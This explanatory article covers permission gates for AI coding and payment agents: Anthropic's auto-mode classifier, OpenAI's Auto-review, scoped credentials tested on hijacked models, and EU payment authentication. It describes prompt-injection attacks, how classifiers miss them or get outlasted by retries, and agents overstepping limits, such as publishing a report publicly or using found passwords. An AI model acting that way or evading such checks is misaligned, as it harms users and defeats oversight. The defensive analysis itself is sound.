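In the design Anthropic published in March, the classifier works in two stages. First, a model instructed to block when in doubt gives a one-word verdict. Most actions pass at this stage. If the verdict is to block, the model processes the same material again, this time with reasoning, and can reverse the decision. Using the slower second stage only for these actions reduces computation.

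The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Claude Code removes Claude's own explanations, so Claude can't talk the classifier into approving something. It also removes the results of tool calls, such as the text of files and web pages, because attackers plant instructions there.

Suppose a web page contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to some address for "validation", and Claude follows it. The classifier receives the user's request, which had nothing to do with sending passwords, and the command that sends them, but not the web page.

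This works because an attacker who plants text in a web page can't write the user's messages. The registered phone protected Instagram accounts for a similar reason. But malware that starts Claude Code itself can write the user's message or select the no-approval mode.

The classifier doesn't see tool results, so it sometimes lacks facts it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and Claude cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the ID or guessed it. Anthropic tried including Claude's explanations and the tool results, but the classifier then missed more actions that the user hadn't authorized. It missed the fewest when given tool calls alone, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic now also gives the classifier the project's file of standing instructions for Claude.

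Claude itself still reads the web page, so Anthropic added a second defence. A separate check scans tool results before Claude receives them and adds a warning to any that look like an attempt to redirect Claude.

A user can lift some blocks by giving specific permission in the chat. For example, to allow a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, the user has to name the branch, so "you can force-push" isn't enough. The permission normally covers one action. Users can also set limits in the chat, such as "don't push", but a deny rule is safer. The classifier finds chat limits by rereading the conversation at each check, so a limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation.

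If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode restarts when the user approves the action. If no user is present, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets Claude continue, whereas in March it ended the run.

### One gate for four kinds of failure

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. An overeager agent understands the task but goes further than the user would allow, for example by using a password it happened to find. An agent can make an honest mistake, such as deleting a shared resource it mistook for a test copy. An attacker can redirect the agent with planted instructions. Finally, the model may be misaligned, meaning it pursues a goal of its own, though Anthropic said in March that it did not currently see this in practice.

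The classifier can block an action without knowing which of these caused it. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, though nobody had attacked it. The leak would have been just as bad if a planted instruction had caused it, and the reason to block it would have been the same, since the user hadn't asked Claude to publish anything.

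Judging actions in context also helps the classifier detect harm that takes several steps. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat a chain of commands as one action. If Claude writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to evaluate what the script does.

The gate is unlikely to work equally well against all four. Anthropic tuned it on overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, for which it had real examples. Anthropic points out that the gate can still stop a model that hides its reasoning if the resulting action breaks a rule, which is true when the harmful action looks harmful. Trębacz and colleagues warn users not to rely on OpenAI's similar reviewer against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a request that appears innocent.

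### The March tests

Before the launch, Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real, harmless tool calls by its employees. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Attempts to send data out missed |
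|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage nearly eliminates false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Anthropic accepted this because users would go back to skipping approval if one in twelve actions were wrongly blocked. A company with more to lose might prefer the stricter first stage.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that someone noticed.

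In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to a force-push. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode in April on deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode missed a far larger share of dangerous actions than in Anthropic's test. The researchers attribute the difference to the tasks and do not think it contradicts Anthropic's figure. Their result fits Anthropic's own diagnosis, since a vague request gives the classifier little to compare an action with. Users can help the classifier by naming exactly what they want changed.

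The limit on repeated blocks matters because each new attempt gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If every attempt to send data out had an independent 5.7% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 16% of the time, and at least one of twenty about 69%. Real attempts resemble each other, so the true figures are probably lower. Still, because repeated blocks no longer end the run, an owner who leaves auto mode running unattended should keep valuable credentials out of its reach.

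### The study of 1,053 testers

For its August announcement, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

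The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had blocked.

The testers would have added little as a second check. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of them. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

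People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

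Fatigue also explains only part of the failure, since even the testers who saw the command early approved it about 83% of the time. Showing people fewer prompts would probably help, but nothing in this study suggests that it would make them careful.

In the earlier mail assistant example, reviewing every message was worth the owner's time only if the owner caught more than about 11% of bad actions. The testers' average was just above that threshold, but their rate after 50 prompts was well below it. The owner might do better than the testers because emails are easier to understand than shell commands.

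### How far to trust the comparison

The testers had little reason to be careful, because the code wasn't theirs and they lost nothing if they made a mistake. A developer who could lose a week's work may look more closely, so the result probably underestimates human approvers. Still, ownership alone seems unlikely to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from users who had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that scored 7 or more, roughly the level of deleting data from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

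These users had real projects at stake, which answers the main complaint about the testers. But they chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have chosen manual approval. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. The gap is evidence in favour of auto mode, but we can't tell from it how much of the gap the classifier caused.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when people let it run for longer. The company reports that business-plan customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. Anthropic did bring in outsiders for several of the tests, including Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that Apollo shared, and Apollo then retested it, adding attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both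 sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that the classifier did more than memorize known attacks, although Anthropic commissioned the work and published the results itself.

The choice of baseline matters more than any of this. Anthropic tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and that user is a weak reviewer. In March it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The August study doesn't contradict that, because it didn't measure how much a careful expert would catch, but it does suggest that a company shouldn't assume its own staff are careful experts.

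### Planted instructions: 0 of 720

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well coding agents resist prompt injection. The company prepared 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as a leak of private data or financial fraud.

| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
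|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models, approval skipped | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

The zero under auto mode is weak evidence that the classifier helps. With approval skipped and no classifier, only about one attack in a thousand worked on the Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The Codex figures are better evidence that a reviewer helps, because Auto-review cut the success rate by more than two thirds.

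Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. This was fair in that every model in the test faced attacks made for a different one. But a real attacker can tune attacks on the model they intend to hijack, so a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. According to The Decoder, OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, by having it compete against defenders, and it found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

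The test also used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the protections in either company's own browser tools. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% figure may already have been out of date.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI introduced Auto-review in April 2026 to deal with the same fatigue, but built it on Codex's sandbox. Codex normally works inside a chosen folder, with no network access and without asking for approval. When it needs to go beyond those limits, it makes a request, and a second agent decides instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes only who reviews the request and does not widen the sandbox.

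Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and had to stop and ask a person after the other 3.

The sandbox removes most of the need for judgment here, because a network block inside it works even if a model misses an attack, while a classifier has to be right each time. Codex users still have to set the sandbox's limits well, or the reviewer will mostly handle routine requests.

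Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, and can look up missing facts. It could therefore check where a job number came from, but it is also exposed to any instructions planted in those results. In OpenAI's tests it refused 99.3% of artificial attempts to use planted instructions to run an attacker's code or send data out, and 90.3% of overeager actions. But testers misled it in some cases, and Trębacz and colleagues caution against treating it as a guarantee of security.

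Like auto mode, Auto-review has a limit on repeated refusals. It interrupts Codex after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews of the same turn. The user can then override a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. This one-time override is safer than an allow-rule, which would also cover later commands that the user hasn't seen.

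OpenAI made Auto-review more prominent in August. According to the blogger Vaughan (2026), version 0.146.1 of Codex made it compulsory for models with strong hacking abilities, whatever the user's settings. Two days later, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), OpenAI added a start-up option that sends approvals to the reviewer and retired an older one called "full-auto". Codex also stopped using credentials in projects the user hasn't marked as trusted, which protects people even if the reviewer makes a mistake.

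### From an option to the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the mode on 24 March as a preview for one business plan. The mode became generally available on 10 July, and on 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual plans and the smaller business plan. On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans the following week. By late November, current versions of Claude Code started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, including those for large companies. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organizations using Anthropic's settings for American health data, and any administrator can turn auto mode off.

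At launch, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. Its September documentation did not list isolation as necessary and described a sandbox or container as extra protection. Better test results may justify some of this loosening, but the classifier still lets some dangerous actions through, and the default now applies to people who never read about the classifier's limits.

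Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask what the user meant, which may make the classifier's main weakness worse. The classifier most often misjudges what a user has agreed to, so an occasional clarifying question could prevent mistakes that the classifier would miss.

The default matters because most people keep it. Auto mode is a clear improvement for the quarter of sessions that used to start with approval skipped. It is probably also an improvement for people with broad allow-rules, since those rules stop working while it is on. People who read every prompt are the most likely to lose protection, but they can switch back to Manual mode.

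### What still waits for a person

Auto mode still leaves some decisions to the user. Ask rules still work, so a company can, for example, require a person's approval before Claude uploads code. Under Anthropic's rules, the classifier should also never approve sending out private code or secrets, even when the user asks. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for important changes to live systems.

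In September the classifier decided whether Claude could delete critical folders, such as the user's home folder or everything on the disk. By November Claude Code had gone back to asking the user when it recognized such a command in a terminal session. If the user doesn't respond within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command and lets Claude carry on with other work. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses such commands without asking until the user sends another message.

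These prompts should be rare enough for people to read, and version control often can't undo the action. The rest of the task can continue while the user is away, and an attacker gains nothing by waiting for the user to leave.

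## Testing narrow credentials on hijacked models

Human approvers and classifiers let some dangerous actions through because they have to judge whether an action is what the user wanted. A service that checks a narrow credential refuses any action outside the credential's scope, regardless of what the user wanted or what reasons the agent gives, so the limit should hold even after an attacker has misled the model. An experiment published in October 2026 tested this on models that were easy to mislead.

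### Compromise and harm

In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) distinguishes between a hijacked model requesting a harmful action and that action being carried out. Tests of agents often count the two as one event. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize report.txt, but planted text tells it to delete the file, and the model requests the deletion. The model has departed from its task, but whether the file is deleted depends on the service that receives the request.

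Let q be the model's request, t the user's task, and I(t) the set of actions and resources that the task permits. Compromise is then

C(q, t) = 1 if q is outside I(t), and 0 otherwise.

Harm also depends on the policy p that the service applies:

H(q, p, t) = C(q, t) × E(q, p)

Here E(q, p) is 1 if the service carries out the request and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, I(t) contains only reading report.txt, so the deletion request makes C equal to 1. H is 1 if the assistant's credential allows deletion, and 0 if it allows only reading. A narrower credential can lower H, but it doesn't change C, because the model has already made the request.

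### One request, four credentials

A language model may make different requests from run to run. If it were run separately with each credential, it might request a deletion with the broad one and a harmless read with the narrow one, and that difference would not be evidence about the credentials. Hagverdiyev therefore recorded each request once and submitted it unchanged under four conditions, resetting the service each time.

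The test used 128 invented scenarios, divided equally among files, calendar, mail and payments. The planted text was meant to make the model destroy or disclose something, cause an outside effect such as sending a message, or widen its own authority. Each of five small models (three to eight billion parameters) ran every scenario ten times.

The broad credential was valid for the task but didn't limit actions or resources. The basic scoped credential listed the permitted pairs of action and resource, such as reading report.txt. A second scoped version also required proof that the sender held a private key, and a third left a separate policy program to decide what to allow.

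| Model | Valid decisions after reading the planted text | Forbidden requests | Carried out with the broad credential | Carried out with any scoped credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 (35.5%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 |
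| All five | 6,374 | 2,054 | 1,649 (25.9%) | 0 |

Even with the broad credential, 405 of the 2,054 forbidden requests failed. In one case, Llama 3.1 requested a calendar that didn't exist. Because of these failures, Llama 3.1 did the most harm even though Gemma made the most forbidden requests. Counting only successful attacks would have made Gemma look slightly safer than it was.

The scoped credentials never blocked a permitted request. After each blocked request, the model had one more turn, and no model used it to do harm. Qwen3 always continued safely, but Mistral did so only about half the time. Doing nothing also counted as continuing safely, so these figures don't measure how often the user got a summary.

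As Hagverdiyev acknowledges, the zeros are unsurprising, because a service that correctly checks requests against a list will refuse anything that isn't on it. The more useful number is 1,649, the count of harmful actions that a broad credential let through and a correct list would have stopped. The private key added no protection here because the hijacked agent still held its own key, but it would help against a thief who copied the token.

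### Small models and simple attacks

Hagverdiyev also ran six banking and calendar tasks from the public AgentDojo benchmark on Llama 3.2 3B. The benchmark recorded a successful attack in 11 of 24 runs with the broad credential and in 0 of 24 with the scoped one. The model completed the user's task in 5 of the broad runs and 6 of the scoped runs, and in 9 of 24 runs without an attack. It often produced malformed tool calls, and in some runs it never reached the planted text. Failure to reach the text doesn't explain the difference in attack success, because 17 scoped runs reached it, compared with 15 broad ones. Still, six tasks on an agent that fails this often are weak evidence about a working product.

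The larger models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, made no forbidden request in 487 valid decisions under attack, so the credentials had nothing to block. Similarly, no injection succeeded against the Claude models in the commissioned test. The planted texts were simple, though, and a stronger attacker would write better ones.

### A mail agent that has to send mail

In one mail scenario, the user asked Llama 3.2 to search a mailbox, and planted text contained an instruction to send a message to attacker@example.test. The model tried to send it, but the service rejected the request because the scoped credential covered only searching.

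Suppose the user had asked the agent to answer the customers in that mailbox. The credential must then allow sending. The owner could limit recipients to people who have written in, but that would include an attacker who planted instructions by email. A list of known customers would keep private data from going to the attacker's own address. It would not stop the agent from sending customers the false bank details from the earlier mail assistant example, because the task permits sending mail to customers.

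The experiment could not have detected this harm. The email lies inside I(t), so C is 0 and therefore H is 0, whatever the email contains. Hagverdiyev noticed a related gap during an earlier pilot, when an agent made the same legitimate payment twice. Each payment was within scope, and the scope could not specify that the payment be made only once.

### Who writes the scope

Hagverdiyev supplied the correct scope for every scenario in advance. Outside a laboratory, someone has to set the scope for tasks that nobody has seen yet. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that derive the scope from hand-written rules, the task, or the user's preferences.

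Narrow credentials are hard to write by hand because the permissions an agent needs change from one request to the next. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub with a common type of token. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. To summarize one repository's open issues, it needs only two read-only tools. A token limited to those two would be ideal until the user's next request, to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. To avoid changing the token for each request, people issue the broad one and leave it in place.

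Sometimes no single scope is the narrowest. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. To read a project's details in Google's BigQuery database service, an agent can hold either a permission that covers 286 operations, including writes, or a read-only one that covers 565. Neither contains the other, so which is narrower depends on whether the owner worries more about altered data or exposed data. Xu found such a conflict in roughly 30% of the tasks generated from Microsoft's table, but in 3.2% of those built from Google's groups of related operations.

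Software can also predict from the task which permissions an agent needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small classifier to choose among 15 permissions and tested it on 100 office tasks. It granted an unnecessary permission on 23% of the tasks and withheld a necessary one on 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, granted an unnecessary permission on 42% and withheld a necessary one on 11%. Withholding a necessary permission stops work, so a company has an incentive to prefer the model that grants more. Either model will grant too much if an attacker can influence the task description.

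Letting the agent's own model write the scope is worse. Surapani and colleagues point out that an attacker could then use a planted instruction to gain wider authority through the process meant to restrict it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that even without an attacker, agents commonly pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, and do so more often after a tool has temporarily failed.

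Asking users for permission doesn't reliably prevent them from sharing unneeded data. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 people to decide what a fictional assistant could share. Participants shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and in over a third of cases even when they recognized it as unnecessary.

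People also tend to leave out details that a scope needs. PAuth, the system proposed in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), derives permission for exact operations from the user's request. According to Hagverdiyev, it could authorize 71 of 100 test tasks as first worded without asking the user, and all 100 after they were rewritten to be more specific. All 634 attack attempts produced a permission prompt, but a prompt stops an attack only if the user refuses, and the testers in Anthropic's study usually didn't.

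### AgentCap: rules written by the developer

AgentCap gives the job to the application's developer, who knows the tools and can write the rules before any attacker is involved. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe how the system handles a payment:

1. The agent proposes the payment and names a purpose from a fixed list, such as paying a bill.
2. A policy program outside the model checks the request against the developer's rules. In the example policy, the agent must already hold permission to check the balance, and the recipient must come from a trusted source.
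3. If every check passes, the program issues a signed token for one call, which expires after 30 seconds.
4. A gateway verifies the token and passes the call to the bank's tool.

The check on the recipient protects most against planted instructions. AgentCap tracks which values appeared in the user's request or in fields the developer trusts. If an account number appears only in untrusted text, such as the note on an incoming transaction, AgentCap refuses the payment. The stated purpose protects much less, because the model supplies it.

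Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, with about 2,000 attacks in all for each model.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks that succeeded with AgentCap | Drop in tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
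| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o only tried to change the agent's written answer, which AgentCap doesn't control. Others exploited gaps in the rules, where the developer had not protected a value or had not marked a field as untrusted. The same rules guarded GPT-5.4, so the two zeros must be partly due to the model. Suresh and Gao finalized the rules before the test and didn't tailor them to particular attacks, but they wrote them after reading the benchmarks' task descriptions. A company's developer won't have a complete list of what users will ask for.

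Circumstances can change after a permission is granted, and the short expiry addresses this weakness too. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 published and repaired flaws in three agent products. In 5, an approval stayed valid after the facts behind it had changed, for example because someone had rewritten the approved script. In the other 12, the approval had never covered the action the agent carried out.

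### Permissions derived from a summary

Progent, an older system, doesn't need the developer to anticipate each task. Before the agent uses any tool, a model reads the user's request and writes a list of permitted calls, with limits on their arguments. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent completed 68% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 78% for AgentCap. It often failed because its list left out a value the agent needed.

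The usual version of Progent writes the list once per session. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found that when the user went on to a second task, the agent completed it in 7 of 60 sessions with the original list and in 41 of 60 when Progent wrote a new list for each request. But to write a new list, Progent has to find the user's latest request, and in a long session the message it picks may not be from the user.

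When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read, the agent's software has a model summarize the earlier part. Claude Code and Codex insert this summary as though it were a message from the user. All 1,108 automatic summaries that Fei and colleagues recorded in the two products were inserted this way. The summary mixes the user's words with text from documents, so a program that derives permissions from the user's message also derives them from the document text.

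In one of their tests, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which listed a different account as a plain fact and gave the agent no instructions. The software then summarized the conversation, and the user asked the agent to pay this month's rent. Progent's new list allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases. When a stronger model wrote the list, it still allowed the payment in 59% of cases. When Progent worked from the user's own messages instead of the summary, it never allowed payment to the attacker's account. The researchers also let an agent act on some of the lists made from summaries, and it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

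The newer models that wrote the summaries were good at spotting planted commands, and flagged them in 219 of 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account. They rarely flagged the false account number, and a better model might not do so either, because a real notice would look the same. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any program that sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote it:

p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ D

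The left side is how much more often the program accepts the account in a genuine notice than in a forged one. D measures how much the text the program reads differs between the two cases, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (no overlap). If the attacker imitates the landlord perfectly, D is 0, and the program must accept both equally often.

The remedy is to record who wrote what. The software attaches a cryptographic code to each user message on arrival and keeps the message word for word. Progent receives only these messages, complete and in order, while the agent still reads the summary. If anything is missing or altered, Progent permits nothing. In 40 attacked sessions, this cut successful attacks from 7 to 0 when the agent read the summary. One attack succeeded in a variant where the agent read the user's messages instead.

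OpenAI made a similar change to Codex's reviewer on 15 October, so that it no longer treats summaries as the user's words. Neither measure helps a user who writes "pay whatever account the notice gives", because that instruction lets the notice determine the account.

### Planning on compromise

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that the most troublesome attacks will contain false claims instead of disguised commands. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and say that the head of department has approved it. A useful agent should pay if that is true, but an agent that ignores every such claim will also ignore real approvals.

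Suppose a genuine request and a forged one look identical to the agent, even after it has made every check available to it. Let p be the probability that it acts. Since the agent can't distinguish the two, p is the same for both:

chance of acting on the forgery + chance of blocking the genuine request = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of these errors therefore has a probability of one half or more. The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that the requests look identical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that they haven't shown such pairs of requests exist in every deployment, and that a reliable check would remove them. A call to the head of department would be one such check.

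This dilemma doesn't arise in their most striking experiment. An attacking model wrote emails to an assistant whose user had not authorized it to send anything, and revised them over as many as 15 rounds. It got the assistant, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to send mail in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, usually by inventing an earlier message from the user and quoting it in the email. The assistant was fooled even though the software had access to what the user had really typed. A read-only credential would have blocked all of the assistant's emails. In Hagverdiyev's terms, C would have been 96.7% and H zero.

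This is a better reason than the theorem to plan for the model being hijacked. Newer models have replaced the one tested and may resist these emails, but an owner can't know in advance which attack will work on the next model.

The theorem matters more for tasks where the user has handed over some judgment, such as "deal with the refund requests". Even there, accepting a forged request and refusing a genuine one can have different costs. In an invented case, 1,000 refund requests look alike and 10 are forged. Paying a forged request costs 5,000 euros, and refusing a genuine one costs 20 euros in delay. Paying them all loses 50,000 euros, and refusing them all loses 19,800. Checking each with the department by phone, at 5 euros a call, costs 5,000 euros and is the best choice. If the requests are instead for meeting confirmations and a forged one costs 50 euros, acting on all of them loses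 only 500 euros, a tenth of what the calls would cost.

An owner can also accept the blocking error completely. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that an agent is protected if it permanently loses every tool an injection could misuse as soon as it first reads untrusted text. The proof holds for almost any model behaviour but excludes some cases, such as a tool whose reply depends on what the agent asked. It doesn't contradict Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, because losing the tools makes the agent less useful. The rule is stricter than the one David C passed on, under which a mail assistant would regain its right to send once it had finished with a message.

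## European payment rules and agent payment mandates: approval for a stated amount and payee

A credential that permits payments usually doesn't specify which bill an agent may pay, so an attacker who captures the agent can pay themselves. Similarly, a thief who controls a bank customer's online session can try to alter a payment after the customer approves it. EU law deals with this by tying each approval to a stated amount and payee. It also specifies which payments don't need approval. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, takes a similar approach to purchases by AI agents.

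### How dynamic linking works

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires a customer who pays online to give at least two of three kinds of proof, unless an exemption applies. The proof can be something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). This process, called strong customer authentication, produces a code that the customer's bank can accept only once.

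For online payments, Article 5 adds four requirements under the name of dynamic linking:

1. The payer knows the amount and the payee.
2. The code is specific to that amount and that payee.
3. The bank accepts the code only for the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering. Otherwise malware could display a harmless payment while requesting a code for a different one.

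The regulation leaves the method to the bank. One option is for the payer's phone to hold a secret key and calculate

code = F(key, amount, payee, n)

Here n is a number used only once, and F is a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. The bank holds the same key and repeats the calculation.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay 480 euros to a furniture shop. The customer's phone shows the amount and the shop's name, the customer approves with a fingerprint, and the phone calculates the code. An attacker who controls the agent then replaces the shop's account with their own and sends the payment to the bank with the customer's code. The bank calculates the code for 480 euros and the attacker's account, gets a different result and refuses the payment. Raising the amount to 4,800 euros fails for the same reason. Sending the genuine payment twice also fails, because the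 code works only once. A single-use code would have stopped the duplicate payment that a scoped credential allowed in Hagverdiyev's pilot.

Dynamic linking helps less if the attacker changes the payee before the customer approves. The phone then shows the attacker's account under whatever name the bank has for it, and the customer has to notice that the payee is wrong. The testers in Anthropic's study mostly missed dangerous commands, though a name and an amount are easier to check than a shell command.

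The code also doesn't cover what the customer is buying, so an attacker could have the shop send different goods of the same price, or send the right ones to another address. The method isn't restricted to payments, however, and a developer could tie a code to the full contents of any tool call.

Another weak point is batch approval, where a customer approves several payments at once and the code has to be specific to the total and the list of payees. If the batch contains 900 euros for one supplier and 100 for another, swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor the list. A bank can tie the code to each amount, but the wording of the regulation doesn't seem to require it.

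Many people would run an agent on the same phone that shows the approval. The regulation requires banks to plan for a compromised phone, for instance by running the approval in a protected environment separate from other software. An agent that could read the banking app's screen and press its buttons would defeat the purpose of asking a person.

### Payments that skip approval

The regulation lets banks skip strong customer authentication for several kinds of payment. Banks can still choose to ask.

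| Kind of payment | Limit on each payment | When the exemption stops |
|---|---|---|
| Small online payments | 30 euros | Earlier payments exceed 100 euros in total, or five in number |
| Contactless payments in shops | 50 euros | Earlier payments exceed 150 euros in total, or five in number |
| Payments to someone on the customer's trusted list | None | The customer changes the list |
| Repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee | The amount first approved | The customer changes the series |
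| Online payments that the bank rates as low risk | Depends on the bank's fraud rate | The payment looks unusual or exceeds the limit |

For small online payments, it is possible to calculate the most a thief could spend before the bank has to ask the customer again. The cumulative limits count only the payments made since the last authentication, and leave out the one the thief is about to make. If the bank uses the limit on the total, the thief can spend 30, 30, 30 and 10 euros. The total is now exactly 100, which doesn't exceed the limit, so one more payment of 30 can go through:

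30 + 30 + 30 + 10 + 30 = 130 euros

If the bank counts payments instead, a sixth payment is possible after five earlier ones:

6 × 30 = 180 euros

The same calculation gives 200 or 300 euros for contactless payments, but for those the thief needs the customer's card or phone.

European payment law limits how much an agent can spend without human approval. Suppose an agent can make online payments from an account holding 10,000 euros, at a bank that exempts only small payments from approval. The agent's credentials give access to the full balance, but an attacker who captures it can take at most 180 euros before someone has to approve a payment.

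The count restarts each time the customer authenticates, so a patient attacker can take more. If the customer approves one payment a week, the attacker could spend up to 180 euros between approvals, or 9,360 euros in a year. The limit mainly gives the customer time to notice the missing money.

The regulation sets no limit on payments to trusted payees. The customer has to authenticate to add anyone to the trusted list, so an attacker who controls only the agent can't add their own account. This protects the customer well when the payee is a landlord, but less well when it is a large online shop, where the attacker can spend the customer's money on gift cards.

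The low-risk exemption depends on the bank's judgment of each payment, based on signs such as unusual spending, an abnormal location or malware. A captured agent might show none of these signs if it spends its usual amounts from its usual server.

However, the low-risk exemption has a safeguard that agent products could copy. Banks must measure their fraud rates over rolling 90-day periods. A bank whose rate stays above the reference level for two quarters in a row must stop using the exemption for payments in that range, which restores the approval step. By contrast, an allow-rule in a coding assistant stays in force no matter how much harm it has let through.

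### What an AP2 mandate is and who signs it

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and tells developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. For protection, AP2 relies on signed records called mandates, which state what the buyer has authorized, rather than on the model's ability to resist attack.

A purchase needs two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card or account, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. The payment mandate contains a hash of the basket, so an attacker who steals it can't use it to pay for a different basket.

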